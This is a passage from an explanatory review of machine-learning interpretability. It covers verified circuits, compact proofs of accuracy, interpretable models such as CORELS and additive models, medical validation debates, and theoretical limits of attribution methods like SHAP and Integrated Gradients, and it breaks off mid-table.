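With monotonicity, the hitting-set relation between abductive and contrastive explanations also carries over to circuits. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal breaks every faithful circuit. The smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set is the smallest faithful circuit, and using only some of the blocking sets gives a lower bound on its size. In a test on 50 images of digits, using blocking sets of up to three components, some of the greedy circuits matched this bound, which proves that no smaller faithful circuits existed for those cases.

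### How often circuits found by sampling failed

The main experiment compared two versions of the greedy search, one that tested each circuit on sampled inputs and one that used the verifier. Both versions fixed the components outside the circuit at zero. The researchers ran both on about 100 batches for each of four image networks, typically with three correctly classified images of the same class per batch. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of objects, TaxiNet is the task of estimating a taxiing aircraft's position, and the other two datasets are the digits and road signs.

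| Dataset | Components in the network | Sampled: circuit size | Sampled: faithful over the region | Sampled: time | Certified: circuit size | Certified: faithful over the region | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 100% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 100% | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 100% | 991 s |
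| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 100% | 180 s |

The 100% figures are true by design, because the second search keeps a circuit only if the verifier approves it. The failure rate of the sampled circuits is more informative. Most of them didn't match the network everywhere in even a small region around the images used to find them, and the certified circuits needed only 2% to 26% more components. A failure means that the outputs differed by more than the tolerance, not necessarily that the circuit and the network would classify the image differently.

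Certification takes a lot of computing time. On CIFAR-10, it took about 50 minutes per circuit, roughly 13,000 times as long as sampling, for a network with only 72 components to consider. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

The results for patching were similar. When the researchers let the frozen values vary over a region, 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zero patching stayed faithful, as did 33% to 63% of those found with average values. On the digits, the certified circuits were slightly smaller than the others, with 17 neurons instead of 19 or 20. But on CIFAR-10 they kept 66 of the 72 filters, so they were hardly simpler than the full network. Even when a certified circuit is small, a person still has to work out what its components do.

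### Turning an explanation into a shorter proof

An explanation of what a network's components do can be used in a proof that the network is correct. If the alarm network had 20 gas detectors instead of two, and its ReLU subtracted all their signals from 1, its 21 yes/no signals would have about 2.1 million possible combinations. Someone who knew nothing about the network would have to run every combination to prove that it is always right. But the ReLU would output 1 when no detector had found gas and 0 otherwise, so a proof that used this fact would have to check only four cases: pump on or off, with or without gas.

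Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a method. They prove statements of the form

average score of the model over all inputs ≥ b,

where the score in their experiments is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A proof is good if it is short, measured by the number of arithmetic operations a computer needs, and if b is close to the true accuracy. Running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof extremely long. At the other extreme, "the accuracy is at least 0%" needs no work at all.

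The researchers trained 151 models, from different random seeds, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model is a very small, single-layer transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The models work in two steps. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the whole number just below it, and then they copy the number that gets the most attention.

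The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, which use different amounts of this knowledge. Three of them show the pattern:

| Proof | Knowledge used | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 99.92% | About 141 trillion |
| Cubic | How the model's output splits into separate paths | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | The account of attention and copying as well | 70.2% | About 2 million |

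The cubic proof relies on the mathematical fact that one of these transformers is right on a sequence if it is right on related sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The proof therefore has to check on the order of 64³ cases instead of 64⁴.

The sub-cubic proof needs even fewer cases because it considers parts of the model separately and assumes the worst about each. This loosens the bound, but knowledge of the model can partly tighten it again. For example, some quantities barely change when one of the numbers changes. The proof splits such a quantity into its average and a small remainder, and assumes the worst only about the remainder. Without this step, the guaranteed accuracy falls from 70% to 35%.

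Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as a harsh form of patching. Ordinary patching replaces the unexplained parts of a model with zeros or averages. A proof has to allow for whatever values would do the most damage, so an explanation that misses something important tends to give a poor bound. In their data, proofs of the same type tended to give tighter bounds for models that more closely fitted the simplified account of attention.

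*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity. Their more important advantage for safety is that the program that computes the lower bound on the model's accuracy must never return a figure above the true value, whatever explanation it receives. A wrong explanation can make the guarantee useless but not false, so nobody has to trust the person who supplied the explanation.

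### Rival accounts of the same networks

A second study, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), used compact proofs to compare competing explanations of small networks. Each network takes two rearrangements of five objects and outputs the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so each network has 14,400 possible inputs. One earlier team had concluded that such networks multiply matrices that represent the rearrangements, and another that they narrow down the answer using certain subsets of rearrangements.

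Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed. The networks learn small sets of vectors, and each rearrangement moves the vectors of a set into one another's places. To test this account, they wrote a program that takes four steps:

1. It builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates how far the ideal network's score for the right answer exceeds its score for any other answer.
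3. It calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the lead in step 2 is greater than the difference in step 3. For these inputs, the real network must also be right.

According to the explanation, the ideal network treats all inputs alike, so step 2 needs only one run. The program averaged 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input.

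The new explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 trained networks, and guaranteed nothing for about half. Many of the networks in that half didn't work in the way the researchers had described, which they discovered only because the failed proofs led them to look more closely. The explanation based on subsets gave a bound of 0% for every network.

Patching hadn't exposed this weakness. Interventions on the network's activations had appeared to support the subset explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which they knew the explanation couldn't hold, and the results again appeared to support it. This is a good reason to ask for more than patching experiments, at least when a proof is feasible.

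A failed proof is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because whoever turns an explanation into a program has to decide how to handle everything the explanation leaves open, and may be more pessimistic than necessary. Wu and colleagues note that the subset explanation contains correct observations, even though its bound was 0%.

Both studies used tasks small enough that the researchers could find the true accuracy by checking every input. The guarantee also covers only how often a model is right and doesn't identify the inputs it gets wrong. With a bound of 95.3% on the number task, the model could still be wrong on almost 800,000 of its 16.8 million possible inputs. The method allows other scores, so researchers could give dangerous mistakes more weight, but they would first have to define those mistakes precisely.

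### Errors that nobody can explain

The main obstacle to longer and more complicated proofs is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. No explanation fits a trained network exactly, and the small differences that remain often have no describable pattern, so a proof has to assume they combine in the worst possible way.

Suppose each of the 20 detectors in the larger alarm network adds an unexplained error of up to 0.03 to the result. The correct result is always at least 0.5 from the threshold. If the errors had random signs, they would mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.13, which is too small to change the answer. But in the worst case they add up to 20 × 0.03 = 0.6, which is enough to change it, so the proof fails.

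The same thing happened in the number task. The part of the model that directs attention is a product of several matrices, and a very simple matrix approximates the whole product with little error. But approximating the matrices one by one, and assuming the worst about how the errors combined, gave a limit on the total error that was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

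Multiplying out the matrices avoids the problem but gives up much of the saving that made the proof short. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors fail to build up across the layers of a network. They suggest that researchers may have to settle for arguments about typical errors instead of the worst case, which would give up part of the guarantee.

### A proposal for bounding what an explanation leaves out

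In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) hope that physics can help with this problem. Physicists can predict how water flows through a pipe without tracking each molecule. Renormalisation is a set of techniques for explaining when this works. It averages out fine details step by step and tracks which quantities still affect behaviour at a larger scale.

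The researchers see signs of similar levels of detail in neural networks. The sparse autoencoder, a popular tool, breaks a network's activations into recognisable units. With only a few units available, it might have one for "scientist", which can split into separate units for Einstein, Turing and others when more are available. An explanation at the coarser level discards the differences between them, and Greenspan and colleagues want a limit on how much those differences could matter.

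In symbols, let X be some behaviour that matters for safety, k the details that the explanation keeps, and u and u′ any two settings of the details it discards. The aim is to prove that

|X(k, u) − X(k, u′)| ≤ ε.

Such a bound would directly address the problem of noise, because it would explain why discarded details can't combine to produce a large effect. It would also apply to deliberate attempts to hide dangerous behaviour in parts of the network that look unimportant. The researchers describe a strict limit on every discarded component as the ideal, but the version they think they can reasonably achieve is probabilistic, despite the paper's title.

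So far this is a plan that calls for a toy model in which researchers could study how networks organise detail, and a general tool to extract descriptions at different scales from real models. The paper leaves both for future work and doesn't prove a bound of this kind for any trained network. Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that a network may have no single natural scale, that the tool may need too much computation for the largest models, and that guarantees that hold in idealised cases may weaken in realistic ones.

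They also list ways an attempt could fail, such as choosing the wrong scale or discarding too much. The most worrying one for safety is based on an idea from physics. Some quantities are called "dangerously irrelevant" because they shrink towards zero as the description gets coarser, yet setting them to zero changes the large-scale behaviour. If a network contained something similar, an explanation could leave it out because it looked negligible, even though the behaviour of interest depended on it.

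## The case for readable models or tested behaviour instead

All the guarantees described so far concern explanations derived from a model after training. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that high-stakes decisions instead need readable models, ones whose whole decision rule a person can follow. Other critics, many of them in medicine, would accept a model that nobody can read as long as it performs well in tests.

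### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an explanation is wrong about some inputs unless it reproduces everything the model does, in which case people could use the explanation instead of the model. A simple model that agrees with the original on 90% of cases misdescribes it on the other 10%, and may reach the matching predictions for different reasons.

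Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model gave weight to race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and race correlates with age and criminal history. A linear model can therefore give weight to race even if COMPAS never uses it. Conditional Shapley values can mislead an auditor in a similar way.

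The dilemma applies to explanations that try to imitate the whole model, not to a proved statement about one prediction. For the alarm, "x₁ and x₂ are enough" is always true, but nobody could rebuild the alarm from it. Rudin separately objects that partial accounts can leave out too much to be useful. In one example, the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look almost identical, so they don't explain why a network would choose either label.

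Readable models also have practical advantages. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to consider it separately, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is left out. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3% for a rule with three inputs.

### Whether accuracy suffers

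Many people assume that a readable model must be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. One piece of evidence is CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS found a provably optimal list in under a minute. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

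This comparison shows that a secret model can be unnecessary, but it provides little evidence about complicated models. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO is better evidence. Entrants had to build a black box and then explain it, but readable models predicted defaults equally well, and one of them won a prize.

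Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They trained ten models to recognise which of 442,067 American survey respondents had ever had a heart attack. The readable one was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a curve for each feature and some terms for pairs of features. It scored 0.843 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the best of the others scored 0.844. The readable model took 0.1 seconds to assess 88,413 people, while the best model took about 19 minutes.

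All ten models scored about 0.89 before the researchers removed two features, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan. Doctors often record these after a heart attack, so they partly reveal the outcome the models are meant to predict. This leak raised the readable model's score as much as the others'. Such a fault is easier to find in a readable model, but only if someone checks for it.

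The readable model's most important features are known exactly, so the researchers could also use them to check other explanation methods. LIME's ten strongest features overlapped with the true ten by 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper describes this as getting about half of them wrong, but an overlap of 0.45 means about six of the ten were right.

Results across many datasets are less favourable to readable models. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets using Elo ratings, a chess system that measures how often a model wins but not by how much. The explainable boosting machine reached 1292 points at best, against 1532 for LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. That 240-point gap means LightGBM should win about four out of five comparisons. However, a model can rank far lower and still lose by as little as 0.001, the margin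 in the heart study.

Readable models sometimes score much lower than black-box models. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results on seven datasets, using a score that is 1 for perfect classification. On one dataset, XGBoost, a black-box model, scored 0.94 and an ordinary decision tree scored 0.84. On another, they scored 0.64 and 0.45. The paper's own readable network scored 0.88 and 0.63 on these datasets, so newer designs can recover some or nearly all of the loss.

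*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) also evaluated readable models, focusing on additive ones. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes that study as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues also compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no consistent winner for classification, so if one readable method performs poorly, a developer can't conclude that the others will too. Methods that search for especially simple models took much longer to train.

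Rudin expects accurate readable models to exist because many models are usually about equally accurate on a limited dataset, and the larger that group is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. This is plausible, but it doesn't prove that an accurate simple model exists for any particular task. Rudin therefore also proposes a rule that doesn't assume one exists, which would require anyone who introduces a black box for a high-stakes use to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

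### Images and language

A pixel has no meaning by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels would explain nothing. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a sparrow, it might match the head, throat and feathers with stored examples and add up the similarity scores. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are built from. The final sum is easy to follow, but a deep network still computes the scores, so a person can see that two heads look alike without knowing whether the network responded to their shape, colour or lighting.

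Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, prefer readable models where they are feasible. But they acknowledge in *Position* that large language models have no known readable form and that explanations after training are often the only tool available. The case for readable models is strong for credit scores or medical risk scores based on a table of facts, but it offers no substitute for a general-purpose chatbot.

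### Readable models can still mislead

*No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) argues that even readable models need computed explanations. People usually explain a decision tree's prediction by listing the tests along its path, but some of these tests may be irrelevant.

Suppose a tree for the alarm checks x₂ first, then x₃ if x₂ is off, then x₁ if x₃ is on. When x₂ is off and the other two signals are on, the path is "x₂ off, x₃ on, x₁ on". But x₁ and x₃ are enough to set off the alarm, so x₂ is irrelevant. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give an example with five features in which two are enough, and report that the number of unnecessary features on a path has no fixed limit.

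They still see a good reason to use such models, because computers can usually find rigorous explanations for them quickly. This brings the case for readable models closer to the case for proofs, since choosing a simpler structure also makes a model easier to prove things about.

### What additive structure makes provable

Neural additive models are a good example. Each feature goes into its own small network, and the model adds up the results:

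f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d).

Here β is a constant, and the model outputs "yes" when f(x) is at least 0. Since each fᵢ depends on one feature, a person can draw it as a curve.

For a "yes" prediction, let Dᵢ be the most that feature i can lower the total by moving within its allowed range:

Dᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − min fᵢ(z), over the allowed values z.

If each feature can vary independently, the worst case for several features is the sum of their separate worst cases. A set S is therefore a sufficient explanation exactly when

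sum of Dᵢ over the features outside S ≤ f(x).

The alarm can be written in this form by giving x₁ two points and x₂ and x₃ one point each, with the alarm sounding at three points or more. With all signals on, the total is 4. Leaving either x₂ or x₃ free can lower it to 3, which still sounds the alarm, but leaving both free, or leaving x₁ free, can lower it to 2, which does not. The explanation therefore has to keep x₁ and one of the others, as before.

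Freeing the features that can lower the total least, before any others, gives the smallest explanation. For example, a loan applicant's total might be 0.95, with possible losses of 0.9 for income, 0.7 for debts, 0.3 for time in the job, 0.2 for age and 0.1 for number of credit cards. Freeing the last three can lower the total by 0.6. Freeing debts as well could lower it by 1.3, which is more than the total, so the smallest explanation is income and debts. An ordinary remove-and-verify run that tested income first would free it, be unable to free anything else, and return the other four features. That explanation is minimal in the sense that no feature can be dropped from it, but it is twice as long as necessary.

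*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an algorithm. A verifier narrows the possible values of each Dᵢ only until it can put the features in order, and it can work on all the small networks at the same time. The algorithm then finds the cut-off by repeatedly halving the sorted list. With 20 features, this takes about five queries to the whole model, compared with 20 for remove-and-verify. Sorting takes longer if two features have almost equal losses, but for networks built from ReLUs the total number of queries grows at most linearly with the size of the model's description. For a general network, finding the smallest explanation can require exponentially many queries.

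The table compares this algorithm with remove-and-verify, which tested the features in order of sensitivity.

| Dataset | Smallest explanation: features | Time | Remove-and-verify: features | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 | 36 s | 16.3 | 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 | 133 s | 3.8 | 408 s |
| Home-equity loans | 5.6 | 318 s | 9.5 | 250 s |

The researchers also tested the usual way of reading these models, which is to plot each curve from a sample of points. They replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced values. Only 31% of the resulting explanations for the credit data and 25% for the home-equity data were sufficient, because sampling can miss a narrow dip in a curve. A model may therefore need a verifier even if its curves can be plotted.

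### What happens when features interact

Additive models can't represent every rule. For example, no sum of separate curves can output "yes" when exactly one of two signals is on and "no" otherwise. Developers can add terms that depend on several features at once, which often makes the model more accurate. But Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) showed in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that finding the smallest sufficient explanation is then, in general, as hard as for an unrestricted network, even if every term involves only a small, fixed number of features. Unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false, no algorithm can be guaranteed to find that explanation with a number of verifier queries that grows only polynomially.

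When terms share a feature, their separate worst cases can no longer simply be added together. In the paper's example, two terms share x₂. When x₂ switches on, one term rises from −2 to 3 and the other falls from 3 to −2. The total is 1 either way, so x₂ can safely be left free. But adding the worst value of each term gives −4, which would require x₂ to be on and off at the same time.

Refaeli and colleagues offer two ways around this. The first is to accept the pessimistic sum, which still produces a provably sufficient explanation, though it may be longer than necessary. The second works when features interact only within small, separate groups. Each group then behaves like a single feature in an additive model, so the algorithm can again find the smallest explanation.

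The pessimistic version gave the shortest explanations on average for four of the nine datasets, and the version with separate groups did so for all nine. For home-equity loans, the grouped version needed 21% of the features, compared with 55% or more for remove-and-verify. In a test on bicycle rentals, allowing terms with four features instead of two raised the model's accuracy score from 0.916 to 0.930, but the algorithm could no longer finish every case. Developers who want both accuracy and proofs must therefore decide which interactions are worth including.

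### Judging a model by its results

Trials show that lithium helps people with bipolar disorder, although researchers still disagree about how it works. Some critics of explainable AI think medicine should likewise judge models by testing them, even when their workings aren't understood. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argued that existing explanation methods were unlikely to give doctors reliable reasons for a decision about an individual patient, and that thorough validation was a more direct route to safe use. In the same year, *Beware explanations from AI in health care* warned against requiring explanations for black-box medical devices, which already made up a substantial proportion of the AI devices the US regulator had cleared or approved.

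*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites the moral argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. *Stop comparing spells* (2026) illustrates this with two imaginary models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. The readable one uses five measurements and catches 75% of cases, while the opaque one uses hundreds and catches 85%. Among 1,000 patients about to have a cardiac arrest, the opaque model would alert doctors to 100 more.

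The paper's first reply is that such gaps often exist because nobody has invested enough in readable alternatives. That is a good reason to try harder, but it doesn't answer this case, where developers have already tried everything. If the opaque model really saves more lives, refusing to use it is hard to defend. But the figures don't show that it does, because they leave out false alarms and what doctors do with the warnings.

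The Inclusive Design Research Centre's *What's Wrong with "Explainable A.I."*, a summary of a magazine article, notes that healthcare algorithms rarely go through testing as rigorous as the approval process for prescription drugs. A randomised drug trial compares outcomes for patients who do and don't receive the drug, whereas a typical model test only compares the model's outputs with stored answers. Such a test can't show whether patients do better when their doctors use the model.

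Ghassemi still supports using explanations to audit and monitor systems, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on one of Ghassemi's talks. This fits the two X-ray studies described earlier, in which saliency maps helped expose a fault in whole networks but didn't help catch individual errors. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) revisits the criticisms of explanations and defends a role for them.

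### What tests can miss

A test supports claims about conditions similar to its own. In the heart study, Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied their 2022 models unchanged to 430,755 people from the 2023 survey, and no model's score fell by more than 0.002. The survey had changed little, so earlier performance predicted later performance well. The COVID-19 networks, in contrast, lost half of their predictive performance on images from another country.

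*Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a similar failure in a network that detected pneumonia. It did well until researchers tried it on outside images, because it had learned to recognise an X-ray machine that one hospital used for its sickest patients. Testing did reveal the problem, but only because the researchers used outside images, and a hospital can't tell from a falling score alone what to fix.

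A model that performs well on average can also perform poorly for some groups. At the threshold chosen for screening, the readable heart model detected 89% of men's past heart attacks but only 75% of women's. The researchers reduced this gap to about one percentage point by editing the model's curves and adjusting its scores for each sex. Using separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well, even for a black-box model, so readability made the correction easier to inspect but wasn't necessary for it.

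Statistical guarantees for predictions have the same weakness. Conformal prediction uses past cases to decide when a model should answer "either", so that its answers include the correct one at a chosen rate, here 90%. The heart models met the 90% target overall, but only reached 82% for people over 60, who were most at risk. Calibrating each age and sex group separately restored the 90% rate, but the readable model then answered "either" for 71% of people over 60, up from 59%.

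If 300 successful tests are enough to rule out a 1% failure rate, ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million successful tests, all from the conditions in which people will use the system. Someone who knows how the model works may be able to choose the dangerous cases directly, as with the gas alarm.

### Whether explanations help people decide

A true explanation might still not help its reader. To test this, researchers could give some doctors only a model's predictions and others the predictions with explanations, then compare their decisions. The test should include cases where the model is wrong, because an explanation can increase overreliance, where people accept incorrect outputs. Asking doctors whether they like the explanations cannot replace this test. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations that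 they misunderstood and misused.

Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed new methods, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation should achieve, and only 11% included a study with users. They used a language model to classify the papers, and its answers matched theirs in 88% of 25 checks. With that many disagreements, the 11% figures could be quite inaccurate, but the large gap between the share of papers proposing methods and the shares with formal definitions or user studies is more convincing. User studies are more common in research on human-computer interaction, which the survey didn't cover.

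They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Used feature attribution | 70.6% |
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Chose a method because rigorous research supported it | 29.4% |
| Didn't know how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% |
| Didn't evaluate faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% |
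| Ran a user study | 11.8% |

The sample is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part. Even so, eight people (23.5%) relied on explanations without checking whether they accurately described the model.

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers should decide what an explanation is for before they decide which properties it needs. A regulator's audit may need explanations that are stable under small changes, while an engineer looking for a bug may care more about speed. A saliency map that correctly highlights a breast lesion is of little use to a radiologist who has already found it and needs to know whether it is dangerous. On this view, it is only a hypothesis that sparsity or stability will help with a particular task, though researchers often treat both as good in themselves.

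Mathematicians can still prove theorems before anyone runs a user study. The paper says that research can begin at any point, and a proof that a method gives unused features a score of zero remains valid however people use it.

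## Whether satisfying axioms tells a user how the model behaves

People who read an attribution usually want to predict the model's behavior, such as whether a higher income would get a loan approved or whether a label on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. The axioms don't guarantee that they can, since a feature that affects the model's output can still score 0.

### Heatmaps of untrained networks

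An attribution can help with such predictions only if it depends on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps do. First, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the heatmaps. Second, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise their training images, and compared their heatmaps with those of normally trained networks.

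Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same heatmap no matter how many layers were randomized. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes in a photograph without using any model.

Integrated Gradients, which satisfies the axioms, had mixed results. The signs of its scores lost all relation to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird in the photograph stayed visible because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. Someone looking at the heatmap could easily mistake a random network for a trained one.

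Later researchers questioned what these tests prove. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a heatmap that highlights the digit may be correct for both the trained network and the random one. They built tasks in which the correct heatmaps for the two networks should differ. In one, each image contained two photographs, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed because it highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) found the opposite problem in the layer-by-layer test, where heatmaps of pure random noise easily get high scores.

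Passing these checks is therefore weak evidence for a method, and failing them on ordinary photographs counts against it less than it first seemed. Tasks like the one with paired photographs are more informative because the researchers know which part of the image determines the answer.

### The user's question as a test

Bilodeau and colleagues set a harder standard. They imagine a user who wants to distinguish between two ways the model might behave near an input x when feature j moves by at most δ. For example, the output might rise with income or fall with it. The user sees only the attribution scores and applies some rule to them, which may include flipping a coin. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

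- Specificity is the probability that the rule chooses the first behaviour when it is the true one, for whichever such model the rule handles worst.
- Sensitivity is the same probability for the second behaviour.

A user who ignores the scores and picks the second behaviour with probability τ has a sensitivity of τ and a specificity of 1 − τ. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution method can do better than this:

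specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

"Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of terms, one for each feature, every feature gets the score its term would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values of feature j further than δ from its current value. A single training example outside the interval is enough. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that behave in either way near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks meet this second assumption. Linear models don't, and most attribution methods do reveal how a linear model behaves.

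The proof uses two models, one with each behaviour, that get the same scores. The rule must therefore pick the second behaviour with the same probability, p, for both models. Its sensitivity is then at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, so the two sum to at most 1.

### Opposite behaviour with the same score

A one-feature example shows how two such models can exist. With one feature, completeness fixes the score as the model's output at x minus its average output on the baseline. Suppose x = 0.1 and the baseline is uniform between −1 and 1.

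The first model is f(t) = t. Its average output is 0, so the feature's score is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1.

The second model is g(t) = −t, lowered by 0.4 wherever t is below −0.5 or above 0.5. This lowers the output by 0.4 on half of the baseline, so the average output is −0.2. The score is −0.1 − (−0.2) = 0.1.

| Model | Output at 0.1 | Average output | Score | Effect of raising t slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
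| f | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | Output rises |
| g | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | Output falls |

A user who reads the positive score as advice to raise the feature would be right about f and wrong about g. Lowering g by a different amount far from x can produce any score at all without changing its behaviour near x. With 0.2 the score is 0, and with 2.2 it is 1. (The jumps in g are only for convenience, since steep slopes would work as well.)

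The gradient at x is 1 for f and −1 for g, so it distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature for small enough changes. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even for such small changes, because their scores also depend on the model's behaviour at a distant baseline. But the gradient may not show how the output responds to a change as large as a pay rise.

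Defenders can reply that this is a worst case and that few real models look like g, so the paper also studies averages over very simple models of the form axⁿ − x. Take n = 2 and x = 1, let a follow a standard normal distribution, and use a baseline distribution with an average of 0 and an average square of 3/4. The score then has the wrong sign whenever a lies between 1/2 and 4, which happens 31% of the time. The paper states that the error rate is between 25% and 50% for any baseline whose average n-th power lies between 1/2 and 1, but a single baseline input of 0.8 meets that condition in this example and gives the wrong sign only about 2% of the time.

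### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks on five tabular datasets, on topics such as credit approvals and the origin of wines, and three datasets of small images. They trained ten networks per dataset from different random seeds and computed attributions for 20 test examples per network. To find out how each network behaved, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs.

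One task, called recourse, was to say whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. The other, detecting spurious features, was to say whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to guessing, but each feature was a single pixel, which is a harsh test for methods whose users look at whole regions.

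The poor result for recourse probably comes partly from taking a high score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. That interpretation is wrong even for a linear model f(x) = w·x, where a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and the average. An applicant with a below-average income gets a negative score for income even if earning more would help. This may be why Integrated Gradients did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, since no value is then below its baseline.

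The theorem also covers readings that take x and the baseline into account, but only in the worst case, and the experiments didn't test such readings. Repeating the experiments on models that companies use, with a reading that corrects for the baseline, would show how much of the failure remains in practice.

### Asking the model directly

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to state the question precisely and then run the model on inputs that answer it. Suppose the user wants to know whether moving a feature changes the output by at least ε, and the output can never change faster than L times the change in the input. If the output moves by ε somewhere, it must also have moved somewhat at nearby points, so random sampling is likely to find the change. With n random inputs, the specificity is 1, and the paper gives the sensitivity as

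1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs of the model give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, the researchers estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs.

Checking one suspicion about an X-ray model this way takes little work, but the user has to have the suspicion first. An attribution can help by suggesting which features to test. The calculation also needs a value for L, which is difficult to prove for a large network. For a small network, a verifier can check every value in the range without sampling.

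### How simple a model has to be

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines which restrictions on a model would make its explanations useful. It assumes a user who knows the type of model and has seen one prediction. Under its weak definition, an explanation is informative if it rules out even one pattern of predictions that the user would otherwise have considered possible on a random sample of other inputs.

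| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
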